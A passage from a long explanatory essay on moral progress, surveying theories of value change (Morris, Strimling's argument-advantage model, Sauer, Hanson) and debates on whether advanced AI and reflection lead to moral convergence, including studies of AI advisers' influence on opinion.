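Foragers move around and own little, so nobody can easily dominate the rest. Farmers need people to do heavy work on land that somebody owns and defends, and fathers who leave land to their sons want to be sure the sons are theirs. Machines make physical strength less important, and an industrial economy wastes talent if it keeps women at home or workers in bondage.

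Morris doesn't think anyone planned this. People try out many ideas, and the societies whose values suit their energy supply grow, conquer others or attract imitators. As he puts it, "each age gets the thought it needs". His theory implies that values will change again if people come to use far more energy than they do now, and that people will go back to accepting lords and masters if energy use collapses.

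The pattern has large exceptions. Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country, yet Qatari women generally need a male guardian's permission to marry. Morris could answer that a state living on gas exports needs women's labor less than a manufacturing country does, but that would mean the work people do matters more than the energy they capture. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on coal and oil. Liberal societies outlasted both, but two contests are weak evidence, and the Soviet army did much of the fighting that defeated Germany.

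The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Morris in the same book. She distinguishes positive values, which people hold, from real moral values, which they ought to hold. She argues that people who hold a value must think it is right, not merely useful. A peasant might obey his lord because he thinks lords have a right to rule. If he learned that he thinks so only because the belief helps get the harvest in, he would have reason to doubt it. So values may support a way of life only while people think they hold those values for some other reason.

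Korsgaard also suggests that people may have some tendency to value what is really valuable, but that it is easily distorted. Farming societies gave a few people enormous power, so perhaps the values of those societies were distorted, and those of foragers and modern people are closer to the truth. This resembles Anderson's view that power makes people morally blind.

Morris answers that there are no real moral values apart from the positive ones. He thinks the values Korsgaard calls real are those of an educated person in a fossil-fuel society. He also doubts that ideology could have fooled farmers all over the world for thousands of years, and concludes that they accepted hierarchy because it worked better for them than the alternatives.

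We seldom know what people at the bottom of farming societies thought, because few of them could write. In 1381 the preacher John Ball asked a crowd of English rebels, "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?" So at least some farmers found equality easy to imagine. But the rebels also professed loyalty to the king, as Morris would expect.

Korsgaard's argument shows that Morris's theory gives nobody a reason to oppose slavery. If slavery became useful again, Morris could predict its return, but he could call it a mistake only by the standards of the age that was ending. The argument doesn't refute his explanation, since a belief can have causes that would embarrass the person who holds it.

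### Arguments that persuade more people

Americans changed their minds about homosexuality much faster than about abortion, and energy use doesn't explain why. Strimling and three colleagues proposed an explanation in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, using 44 years of American polls. They studied 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

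On their theory, opinions on particular issues compete for acceptance. Nearly everyone accepts that harm and unfairness count against a practice, and later versions of the theory add restrictions on liberty to this list. Arguments from authority, loyalty and purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if the widely accepted kinds of arguments support it better than they support its opposite.

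For example, suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split over same-sex marriage, and everyone hears one argument from a random person. Arguments for either side persuade one in five of the conservatives who disagree with them. Arguments for same-sex marriage also persuade one in five of the liberals who disagree, but arguments against it persuade only one in ten. Fifty liberals then switch to supporting same-sex marriage and 25 switch to opposing it, while 50 conservatives switch each way. In the next round, slightly more than half the arguments people hear are in favor, so conservatives start to move in that direction too, even though they find both kinds of argument equally convincing.

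To measure the advantage, researchers ask people a moral question, then ask which arguments on a list support their own answer and which support the opposite one. Suppose the list has four widely accepted kinds of argument. If someone thinks harm and fairness support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues found that people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel largely agree about which arguments support which opinions (*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, 2021).

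The 2019 model fitted past polls closely, but predicting new polls is a harder test. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, first tested how well the measure would have predicted 63 opinions in 2018 from data up to 2010. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for predicting no change.

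They then made forecasts before the results of the next survey came out. The pandemic had delayed that survey by about a year, so they compared the forecasts with opinion in 2021. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 percent of 60 opinions, against 50 percent for guessing. But the typical error was 5.4 points, hardly better than the 5.7 points from predicting no change. The survey's response rate had also fallen from 60 to 17 percent, which makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers excluded 14 opinions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, the forecasts got the direction right 76 percent of the time, but they hadn't registered this exclusion in advance.

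*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between issues. About half the issues concern sex, marriage or abortion, so they provide fewer than 33 independent tests. Opinions also moved faster in societies where people based their moral judgments more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. This may help explain why countries diverged on homosexuality even as many became more tolerant.

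The opinion that homosexuality can be justified fits the theory best. It had the largest advantage on the list, 0.57, and gained support fastest. The odds of someone holding it nearly doubled in ten years, which would take a country from 30 percent acceptance to about 45 percent. The opinion that abortion can be justified had an advantage of 0.20 and gained support less than half as fast.

Recent American polls fit the model less well. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71 percent in 2022 and 2023 to 65 percent in May 2026. Between 2022 and 2026 it fell from 55 to 37 percent among Republicans but stayed at 87 percent among Democrats. The model can't produce a fall like this, because in it conservatives keep moving toward liberals as long as liberals are ahead. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling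 (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, do expect polarization to grow before it shrinks, but only because conservatives change later than liberals.

Strimling and his colleagues accept that political events can outweigh arguments for a while, and Gallup notes that Republicans became less accepting while conservative leaders were attacking diversity programs. If Republicans soon become more accepting again, the decline will look like an interruption. A long decline would suggest that party loyalty can outweigh a large argument advantage.

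Some evidence suggests that arguments themselves change opinions. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal opinions than liberals who seldom do, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, the amount of discussion made little difference. However, strong opinions may also make people discuss politics more.

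Jansson and Strimling (2025) avoid this problem with an experiment, reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, that gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments persuaded mostly conservatives.

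It is less clear whether the argument advantages existed before opinions changed. Once most people accept gay couples, they may find it easier to think of the issue as one of fairness. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether these advantages stay the same over time.

### Does this kind of selection track moral truth?

In the model, arguments about harm win because more people care about harm than about purity. If everyone cared about purity and only half of people cared about harm, the same equations would lead a society toward purity. So the mechanism works whether or not harm matters morally.

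A naturalist realist like Railton thinks moral facts are facts about people's interests, and arguments about harm and fairness are usually about people's interests too. On his view, a society that selects opinions by such arguments is selecting them by evidence of moral truth, so selection and truth-tracking can be the same process. Non-naturalists need a further reason to think the arguments most people accept are the right ones.

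Even for a naturalist, the arguments have to be accurate, but the surveys record only which arguments people think apply. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which both supporters and opponents of decriminalizing sex work appealed to harm. How much people cared about harm in general did not predict their attitude to sex work. Some participants may have taken a side first and then looked for an argument that would persuade their listeners.

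The theory's failures suggest another limit. Giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens had one of the largest argument advantages, 0.47, yet support for it fell across the 25 countries with data. In 35 countries, people on average also became more willing to say that parents can be justified in beating their children, although the widely accepted arguments count against doing so. Citizens may think they would lose something by sharing their rights, whereas most people lose nothing when same-sex couples can marry. If arguments about harm and fairness succeed mainly when people lose little by accepting them, this process will track moral truth least well where that truth requires people to give up the most.

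### Institutions that keep improvements in place

An improvement won't last if each generation has to be persuaded of it again. Sauer thinks moral progress happens in institutions more than in individual minds, and that institutions preserve those gains. For example, before Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, voters declared their choice in public, and a landlord could evict tenants who voted against his wishes. Afterward, tenants could vote freely without having to be brave, even if their landlords were no more tolerant. Their children inherited this protection and didn't have to win the argument again.

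Sauer thinks that selection acts on a society's rules as one generation passes them to the next, and that it favors good rules, so moral gains accumulate. He calls the result teleology, a word that usually implies a goal, but he denies that history is heading for a final, perfect state. He adapts an image from the novelist E. L. Doctorow, in which a driver can make a whole trip while seeing only as far as the headlights reach.

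The persistence of institutions wouldn't by itself give history a direction, because bad institutions resist change as well as good ones. In an invented example, a society has a 50 percent chance of gaining a good institution in each generation and a 50 percent chance of losing one, so there is no trend. If existing good institutions prevent half of the losses, the society has a net gain of five good institutions on average over twenty generations. If bad institutions also prevent half of the gains, the trend disappears.

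Sauer therefore has to explain why good rules are more likely to survive. He says that as societies grow, they include more people in cooperation, on fairer terms. He adds that people who experiment with new ways of living show that old restrictions were unnecessary, and that scientific discoveries undermine prejudices about group differences. Each of these processes can fail, though. Plantations also brought large numbers of strangers together, and scientists once supplied arguments for racism. Generations of Americans reliably handed down slave laws for about two centuries.

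Unlike Huemer, Sauer thinks we can explain moral progress without moral truths. He rejects the argument from convergence on the grounds that people in different cultures and periods have always broadly agreed about moral values. If they always broadly agreed, there is no convergence for moral truth to explain. But people can agree that fairness matters and still disagree about whether it applies to slaves, and Huemer can say that this disagreement has shrunk.

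### Hanson on cultural drift

Sauer expects each generation to pass on somewhat better rules on average, whereas Hanson expects values to get worse at keeping a culture alive unless something eliminates the failures.

Hanson compares cultures to species. Genes change at random, mostly for the worse, and species survive because selection removes the harmful changes. There used to be many small, poor cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs worked badly. Trade, schools and mass media have since merged many of them into a few large ones, while wealth and peace have let even badly adapted cultures survive. Activists now also change norms quickly. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning changes in values that selection is too weak to correct.

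Drift can still have a direction. Hanson thinks foragers' attitudes come more naturally to people than farmers' attitudes do, and that people return to them when they are rich and safe enough. Morris and Cofnas also think modern people have returned to some of the foragers' values. But Morris thinks these values spread because they suit an industrial economy, while Hanson thinks they spread because such an economy makes people rich and safe enough to return to them.

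In *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, Hanson offers another explanation, that evolution may have led people to judge their status by their absolute wealth. If so, nearly everyone in a rich country now acts like a member of an elite, with more schooling, art and travel, less violence, wider moral concern and fewer children.

He doesn't think selection has weakened everywhere. Competition still eliminates badly run businesses, so he expects drift mainly in the parts of life that markets don't control, where people are also under strong pressure to conform. He thinks the strongest selection has usually come from harsh competition that people consider immoral, such as war among farmers and capitalism in industrial societies.

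Low fertility is his clearest evidence that modern values are badly adapted. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.25 and that more than half of all countries were below replacement. South Korea's rate that year was about 0.75. At that rate, each generation is about 36 percent as large as the one before, so the grandchildren's generation is about 13 percent as large as the grandparents'.

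The Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, numbered about 410,000 in North America in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2000. If they kept doubling every twenty years, they would outnumber today's US population in a little under 200 years. Hanson thinks insular, fertile groups like the Amish could replace our culture after a long decline, and that much of what we cherish could be lost. He would rather have capitalism reshape our norms first, for instance through investors who pay parents to raise profitable children.

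Birth rates are hard to project over two hundred years. Iran's fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two some twenty years later. A group with a high birth rate can also lose its children to the majority. A group whose couples each raise six children triples every generation if all the children stay, but stops growing if two-thirds leave. The Amish keep about 85 percent or more of their children, partly by ending formal schooling after eighth grade. They rely on outsiders for hospitals and national defense, which they couldn't do if they became the majority.

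It is also unclear whether liberal values cause low fertility. Birth rates are far below replacement in China, Russia and Thailand as well as in Sweden, and Iran's fell under clerical rule. Israel is rich and holds competitive elections, but its women have nearly three children on average, and even its secular Jewish women have about two. So a culture could probably raise its birth rate without giving up its opposition to slavery or torture.

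Hanson's two explanations of drift don't account for low fertility very well either. Women in foraging societies typically have five or six children, so a return to forager attitudes wouldn't by itself produce small families. High-status people in farming societies often raised more children than their neighbors, so feeling rich wouldn't obviously make people have fewer.

Readers of Hanson's blog have raised Moore's objection that a value's success in spreading doesn't make it good. Hanson replies that this applies no more to his view than to any other specific claim about what is valuable. His better answer is that people who care about something unusual in our civilization, such as open inquiry, can preserve it only by combining it with habits that help its holders survive. This treats survival only as a means, so nobody has to believe that whatever survives is good. But people still have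 to decide how much they would give up for survival, since someone who values open inquiry, for example, might not want to save it by taking girls out of school.

A moral realist might even welcome weaker selection. Street compared selection's influence on our values to wind and tides that push a boat off course. If that influence has weakened, people who can recognize moral truths have a better chance of following them. On Hanson's view, nobody is guiding how values change. The realist may be right about how people came to reject slavery, but those people's descendants would still have to avoid being replaced by people who think differently.

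## Will people with advanced technology agree on what is good?

If people gave up slavery because they came to see that it was wrong, then people who know more and reason better than we do should see more of the moral truth, and very capable AI could help them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely managing something they aren't suited to. An AI system designed for philosophy might answer moral questions that people have failed to answer for millennia, and people could then act on the answers.

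William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give another reason for hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), although they argue that it isn't enough. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI adviser could help them find out who is right. There is some evidence that AI can correct factual beliefs. In a 2024 study by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a chatbot argued with more than 2,000 Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But giving up a false belief about the facts is not the same as changing your mind about what is good.

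### What intelligence doesn't guarantee

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that intelligent minds will agree on goals. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could excel at all three and want only to calculate the digits of pi. Studying ethics might help it predict what people will do, but wouldn't change what it wants.

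The thesis doesn't refute moral realism, because realism is a claim about moral truth and the thesis is about what possible minds could want. A mind might know that slavery is wrong and not care. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if everyone who fully understands moral truth is moved by it, because a superb planner might lack whatever ability full understanding requires. He claims only that such minds are possible, not that they are common. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the thesis may be false of minds produced by natural selection but true of those produced by some AI training methods. Still, anyone who expects very intelligent beings to be good has to explain why the ones that come to exist would care about moral truth.

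This is one of several things that have to go right before moral truth can shape the future. Jim Buhler's *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, a forum post from 2023, lists seven:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognize it.
3. People find something they take to be the moral truth.
4. They accept it, however strange it seems.
5. They are right about it.
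6. They succeed in acting on it.
7. They never stop.

Buhler adds that even then, they will have little influence if people with other values are better at gaining power.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all seven succeeding would be 21 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be less than 1 percent. But moral progress so far has required less than all seven steps. One reader objected that humans fail at several of them, yet moral facts still occasionally influence us. If Huemer is right, slavery ended even though abolitionists saw only part of the moral truth and followed it imperfectly. Buhler accepts this but replies that the more complicated the moral truth is, the further from it imperfect people are likely to end up.

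A realist can defend some steps better than others. The first is what realists believe. The second and third are easiest for naturalists, who can say that people study moral facts much as they study health. Greater intelligence should also help with the fifth and sixth, which require avoiding mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, suggested in reply to Buhler that a civilization may not be able to become very powerful without doing philosophy and caring about the results. Philosophy gave the West logic and science, for example. If he is right, a powerful civilization would probably manage most of the later steps too.

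Buhler said this objection made him somewhat less sure of his argument, though he thinks the objection works only if the orthogonality thesis is almost completely false. Another reader pointed out that Europeans also used their science to conquer and exterminate people. This suggests that people can be very good at inquiry and still ignore its moral implications.

The fourth and seventh steps are the hardest to defend. Buhler quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who says that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but "wouldn't feel obligated to follow its commands". Tomasik cares about ethics and has spent years trying to reduce suffering. But he cares about suffering itself, and would go on caring about it even if the moral truth were that he should care about something else.

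### A narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future will go very well only if some people are willing to do whatever turns out to be best. Philosophers call this being motivated to promote the good *de dicto*. A person with this motivation might help the poor because she thinks this is best, but would switch to something else if she learned that it was better.

The paper's main question is whether most people with power will reach widespread, accurate and motivational convergence (WAM-convergence), meaning that they agree on what is good, are right about it and want to bring it about. Some readers of early drafts were so confident of this convergence that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future, since he would eventually work out what was best and do it.

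If good futures are rare, reaching one requires people to agree very closely on what is good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. They picture a future's value as a product of factors, each between zero and one. In an invented example, a society that scored 80 percent on each of ten factors would achieve only about 11 percent of the possible value. A society could therefore abolish poverty and disease and still lose most of that value, for instance by mistreating digital minds (conscious computer programs, if these are possible).

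### Why agreement and progress so far are weak evidence

Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and freedom. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. For example, some people think a good life consists of pleasure and others think it consists of getting what one wants, but both groups want hospitals. With much better technology, the first group might turn themselves into beings who feel constant bliss and want hardly anything, and the second group would think the first had ruined their lives.

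People also have reasons to conform. Polygamy was once a defining practice of the Mormon Church. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of today's moral agreement may come from similar pressures, which might disappear if groups no longer needed one another's approval.

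Finally, people haven't reflected very much yet. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 meters but may be very far apart after 100 miles. The paper models reflection as a random walk. If two people start at the same point and each take 10,000 random steps of one unit along a line, they will typically end up about 141 units apart.

This assumes that nothing pulls them together. If each step also took them 1 percent of the way toward a shared truth, the typical gap would level off at about 10 units, however many steps they took. A weak pull is enough to stop views from drifting apart indefinitely, but a gap of 10 units might still be too wide if the target is narrow. The random walk shows what to expect if moral truth has no pull, but a realist who thinks moral truth guided abolition will say it has one.

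MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think past progress shows much of a pull toward moral truth, partly because of the hindsight problem. They also suggest three other explanations for the spread of liberal values. It may have been a single event that could easily have gone differently, with other values spreading instead if, for example, Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may favor liberal values, in which case the trend could end once machines do all the work and human labor loses its economic value. Or global trade may have given countries a reason to adopt one another's values. Each of these could explain the moral changes of the past few centuries without giving us any reason to expect more progress.

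Not everyone would even agree that past changes in values were an improvement. Total utilitarians think adding happy people makes the world better, so they might regard smaller families as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had never averaged fewer than four children.

What caused real moral progress in the past may not work on the problems that remain. Protest helped many oppressed groups, but chickens can't protest. Digital minds might be able to, but their designers could make them enjoy serving people and never complain, even if their servitude was wrong. People who don't exist yet can't ask to be created or ask not to be created.

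### Would people take the advice?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human. Each person might run billions of simulations of how her own views would develop over millions of years of thought, but she might not want to follow the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that, after enough reflection, she would no longer think her partner's interests deserve special weight, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

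She might also be unable to follow the argument. The paper compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. It's a good comparison, and it also suggests how the problem might be solved. No one could have persuaded the priest in an afternoon, but people came to care about online privacy after writing, printing and computers had each changed what privacy involved. Huemer's reformers also succeeded by asking people to take one small step at a time. People could come to accept a superintelligent AI's advice in the same way if they had generations to get used to it, though they might make the most important decisions long before then.

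Wealth might make people more willing to do good. A person can use only so much food and housing, but there is nearly always someone else to help. Let *x* be what she spends on herself and *y* what she gives away, both in thousands of dollars a year, and suppose that her satisfaction is

$$U = 100\ln x + y$$

Another thousand dollars spent on herself adds about 100/*x*, and another thousand given away adds 1. So she will spend her first $100,000 on herself and give away the rest. With an income of $100,000 she gives nothing, but with $10 million she gives 99 percent.

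Actual billionaires don't behave like this. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought notes that they reinvest most of their income, so gifts are perhaps 20 to 50 percent of what they spend, and some may give more later. The 6 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence against the hopeful view than it first appears. However, very rich people could develop selfish desires with no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than their rivals, and those who give may give to the wrong things.

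### The argument under realism and under antirealism

The paper's central argument is that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

If there is an objective moral truth, people are more likely to end up with the same correct moral beliefs, but less likely to act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the moral truth to strike most people as weird or even alien, because nothing ensures that it matches what they want. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to learn the moral truth, as when they avoid a lecture on how much they ought to give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. If they are right, everybody could learn the truth and still act as they did before.

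This problem is more serious for some realists than for others. On Railton's view, most people would gain from the right arrangement and so have a reason to support it. But some people would lose, and slaveholders resisted abolition for that reason even when they understood the arguments.

If antirealism is true, the motivation problem mostly goes away, because morality is much closer to what people already care about. The paper concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. In the simplest version, the future is good by my standards if it matches my present preferences. Other people's preferences differ from mine, so they can't all follow their own and also converge on mine.

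More sophisticated subjectivists say that what counts is what a person would want after ideal reflection. People might still want different things by then, because they would have to choose how to reflect, and subjectivists can't easily say that one way is objectively correct. Each person would have to decide, for example, how much to trust her first intuitions and how much to value a simple theory. Even two people who became utilitarians and thought that only pleasure and pain matter would have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, perhaps including kinds that no one has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices "free parameters". If there were ten, and two people had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only 35 percent of the time.

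Some early readers replied that exact agreement wouldn't matter, because after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Forethought answers that this may be like a six-year-old's confidence that he and his classmate will be best friends forever, since both people will have changed almost beyond recognition.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems is less plausible than it looks. They argue that what humans happen to have in common is too vague to lead them all to the same specific view. Something about the world would have to lead them there, such as the strength of the arguments for that view or the felt goodness of certain experiences, and that might guide other intelligent beings too. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether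 moral facts exist with the question of how far beliefs about what we ought to do converge as people understand the world better. Realists and antirealists would then be making different predictions, though nobody can yet observe the outcome.

### Getting most of what everyone wants

People don't have to agree on what is good if they can trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, natural life near home, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such bargains moral trade. On a small scale, someone might agree to start recycling if his neighbor stops littering, because each thinks the exchange makes the world better.

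MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade between people with different values is the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Advanced AI could find mutually beneficial deals and perhaps make contracts that nobody could break. For example, a minority that cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, which would be cheap if the others didn't care much either way.

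Trade is less useful between groups that both want as much as possible of the same thing. If one group wants every galaxy to worship its god and another wants every galaxy to worship a different god, neither has much to offer the other. The paper estimates very roughly that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies, and only some of those altruists would have the right values.

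Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she could threaten to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out such threats and 99 percent on good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only 2 percent of its value, since 99 − 1 = 98. If they count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. They note that existing blackmail laws don't cover every such threat, and that it may be hard to write laws that do.

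Trade also requires that the people with the right values have something to trade. A commenter called OscarD explained why this makes concentrated power dangerous, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agreed with him in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* Suppose a tenth of people have the right values, and a tenth of the world's power is enough to secure 60 percent of the possible value through trade. If everyone shares power equally, the future achieves 60 percent of the possible value. If one randomly chosen person has all the power, there is a 10 percent chance of an ideal future and a 90 percent chance of a poor one, so the expected value may be little more than 10 percent. It would probably be even lower in practice, because the people who seize power aren't a random sample.

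Spreading power widely isn't enough if a majority can ban whatever it dislikes. All these hopes also fail if an early decision causes lock-in, fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations can't change them. In a later essay in the same series, MacAskill argues that events this century could have effects as lasting as extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response, accepts that the effects could last but doubts that anyone can predict whether they would be good. For instance, if people stopped dying of old age, the powerful might keep their prejudices forever, or they might have time to learn from their mistakes.

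### From under 1 percent to between 5 and 10

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent, after studying them more closely. An expected value of 10 percent could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best possible future and otherwise a future with no value, or it could mean a future certain to be a tenth as good as the best.

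The figure is a personal judgment, and it leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can't give a negative result, although people could easily create a future worse than none, for example by taking wild animals to other planets where they would suffer. Moorhouse replies in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures unlikely or unimportant, but wanted to focus on making good futures better. He adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than the world today.

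OscarD was more hopeful about persuasion. Even if most people never look for moral truth, he wrote, the few who do could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse agreed that this would work if true moral views were also more persuasive, but he worried that some bad ideas might spread better. OscarD answered that as long as true views are at least as persuasive as false ones, the truth seekers' efforts should still have some effect amid the random changes. The paper's random walk leaves out this weak influence, which needs time to work, and lock-in would cut that time short.

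The critical response also objects that the paper assumes people find moral truth by reflecting. If they instead perceive it through a moral sense, an AI adviser without that sense might mislead them. A participant in the discussion thread asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect to miss. He would rather make society better at improving from wherever it is, even if it never reaches the ideal. The two approaches often recommend the same things, such as preventing threats and keeping power widely shared, but they could conflict if a comfortable, stable society made further improvement impossible.

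### What AI advisers do to people's opinions

If AI advisers bring people's moral views together, Hassan's demand to know how the agreement came about will still apply, because people who all consult the same adviser may just be repeating what it told them.

Early experiments suggest that this could happen. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When participants read a piece of this advice, their own judgments tended to follow it, although most thought they would have judged the same way without it. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI system draft statements of common ground for small groups of British people discussing divisive political questions, and the groups ended up less divided. Neither study can show whether anyone moved closer to the truth.

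Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when an AI adviser also learns from the people it advises. In their mathematical model, the adviser and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the adviser's latest opinion. The adviser forms its opinion by combining the users' opinions, giving each a weight of λ₁. Each user gives the adviser's opinion a weight of λ₂.

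The users' mistake is to treat the adviser as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it. They count their own evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the adviser. Each round trip from users to adviser and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if this number is 1 or less, and is certain to miss it if

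$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the number is 1.1, the earliest opinions have nearly 14,000 times their original weight after 100 round trips, while the users have only about 200 times as much evidence as after the first round. New measurements can then hardly change anyone's mind.

Missing the truth in this model only means not being exactly right, so the group could still settle very close to it. People may also give less weight to an adviser when they know it has pooled the opinions of millions of strangers. But the model shows that honest people seeking the truth can get stuck on a false answer even as evidence keeps coming in, so moral realists can't assume that more advice and more time will always help.

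The researchers also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had no information except their opinions. In every case their views converged near one extreme or the other. Real people might not behave like this, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

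The only data from real users came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and early 2024. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, trained on more recent human data.

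That fits the idea of a feedback loop, but Qiu and colleagues call it early evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not. The study also measured only which subjects people brought up, and those can change without their beliefs changing. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion every week and never mentions animals may have the same opinions about both as before. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by running randomized experiments on their own chatbots and following users for longer.

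## Can good values survive competition? Arguments from 1998 to 2026

Even if people agreed on what is good, they could still lose to rivals who ignore it. Huxley warned that a society could ruin itself by too much self-restraint, and writers on the far future have applied the same worry to whole civilizations. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the process in which competitors give up something they care about, such as safety or leisure, because keeping it would put them behind. This can happen even if nobody stops valuing leisure, because those who insist on it may gradually lose influence.

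### A race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson described a future in which selection is extremely strong, long before he began to worry that it was too weak to correct cultural drift. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he asked how a civilization would behave after settling new stars for a very long time.

Hanson assumes that settlers want different things, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first. A colony grows for a while and then launches small craft, which he calls seeds, toward stars farther out. After many generations, the settlers at the frontier will be those whose ancestors moved fastest, for whatever reason.

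Suppose colonies grow for 100 years and then launch seeds that fly 100 light-years at 90 percent of the speed of light. Each step takes about 211 years, so the frontier advances at 47 percent of light speed. Now suppose some colonies use half their resources for art, comfort and large families. If resources double every ten years, these colonies need ten more years to build the same number of seeds, so they advance at 45 percent of light speed. When the fast settlers have gone 10,000 light-years, the others are about 450 light-years behind, and the stars they reach are already settled.

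Dust and cosmic rays destroy most seeds on the way. Hanson calculates that at the very front, only one seed per colony survives, on average, to found another colony. If two survived, some colonies could launch fewer seeds a little earlier and pull ahead. Making seeds sturdier also greatly improves their chances. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the risk per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, because surviving the full risk is equivalent to surviving half the risk twice.

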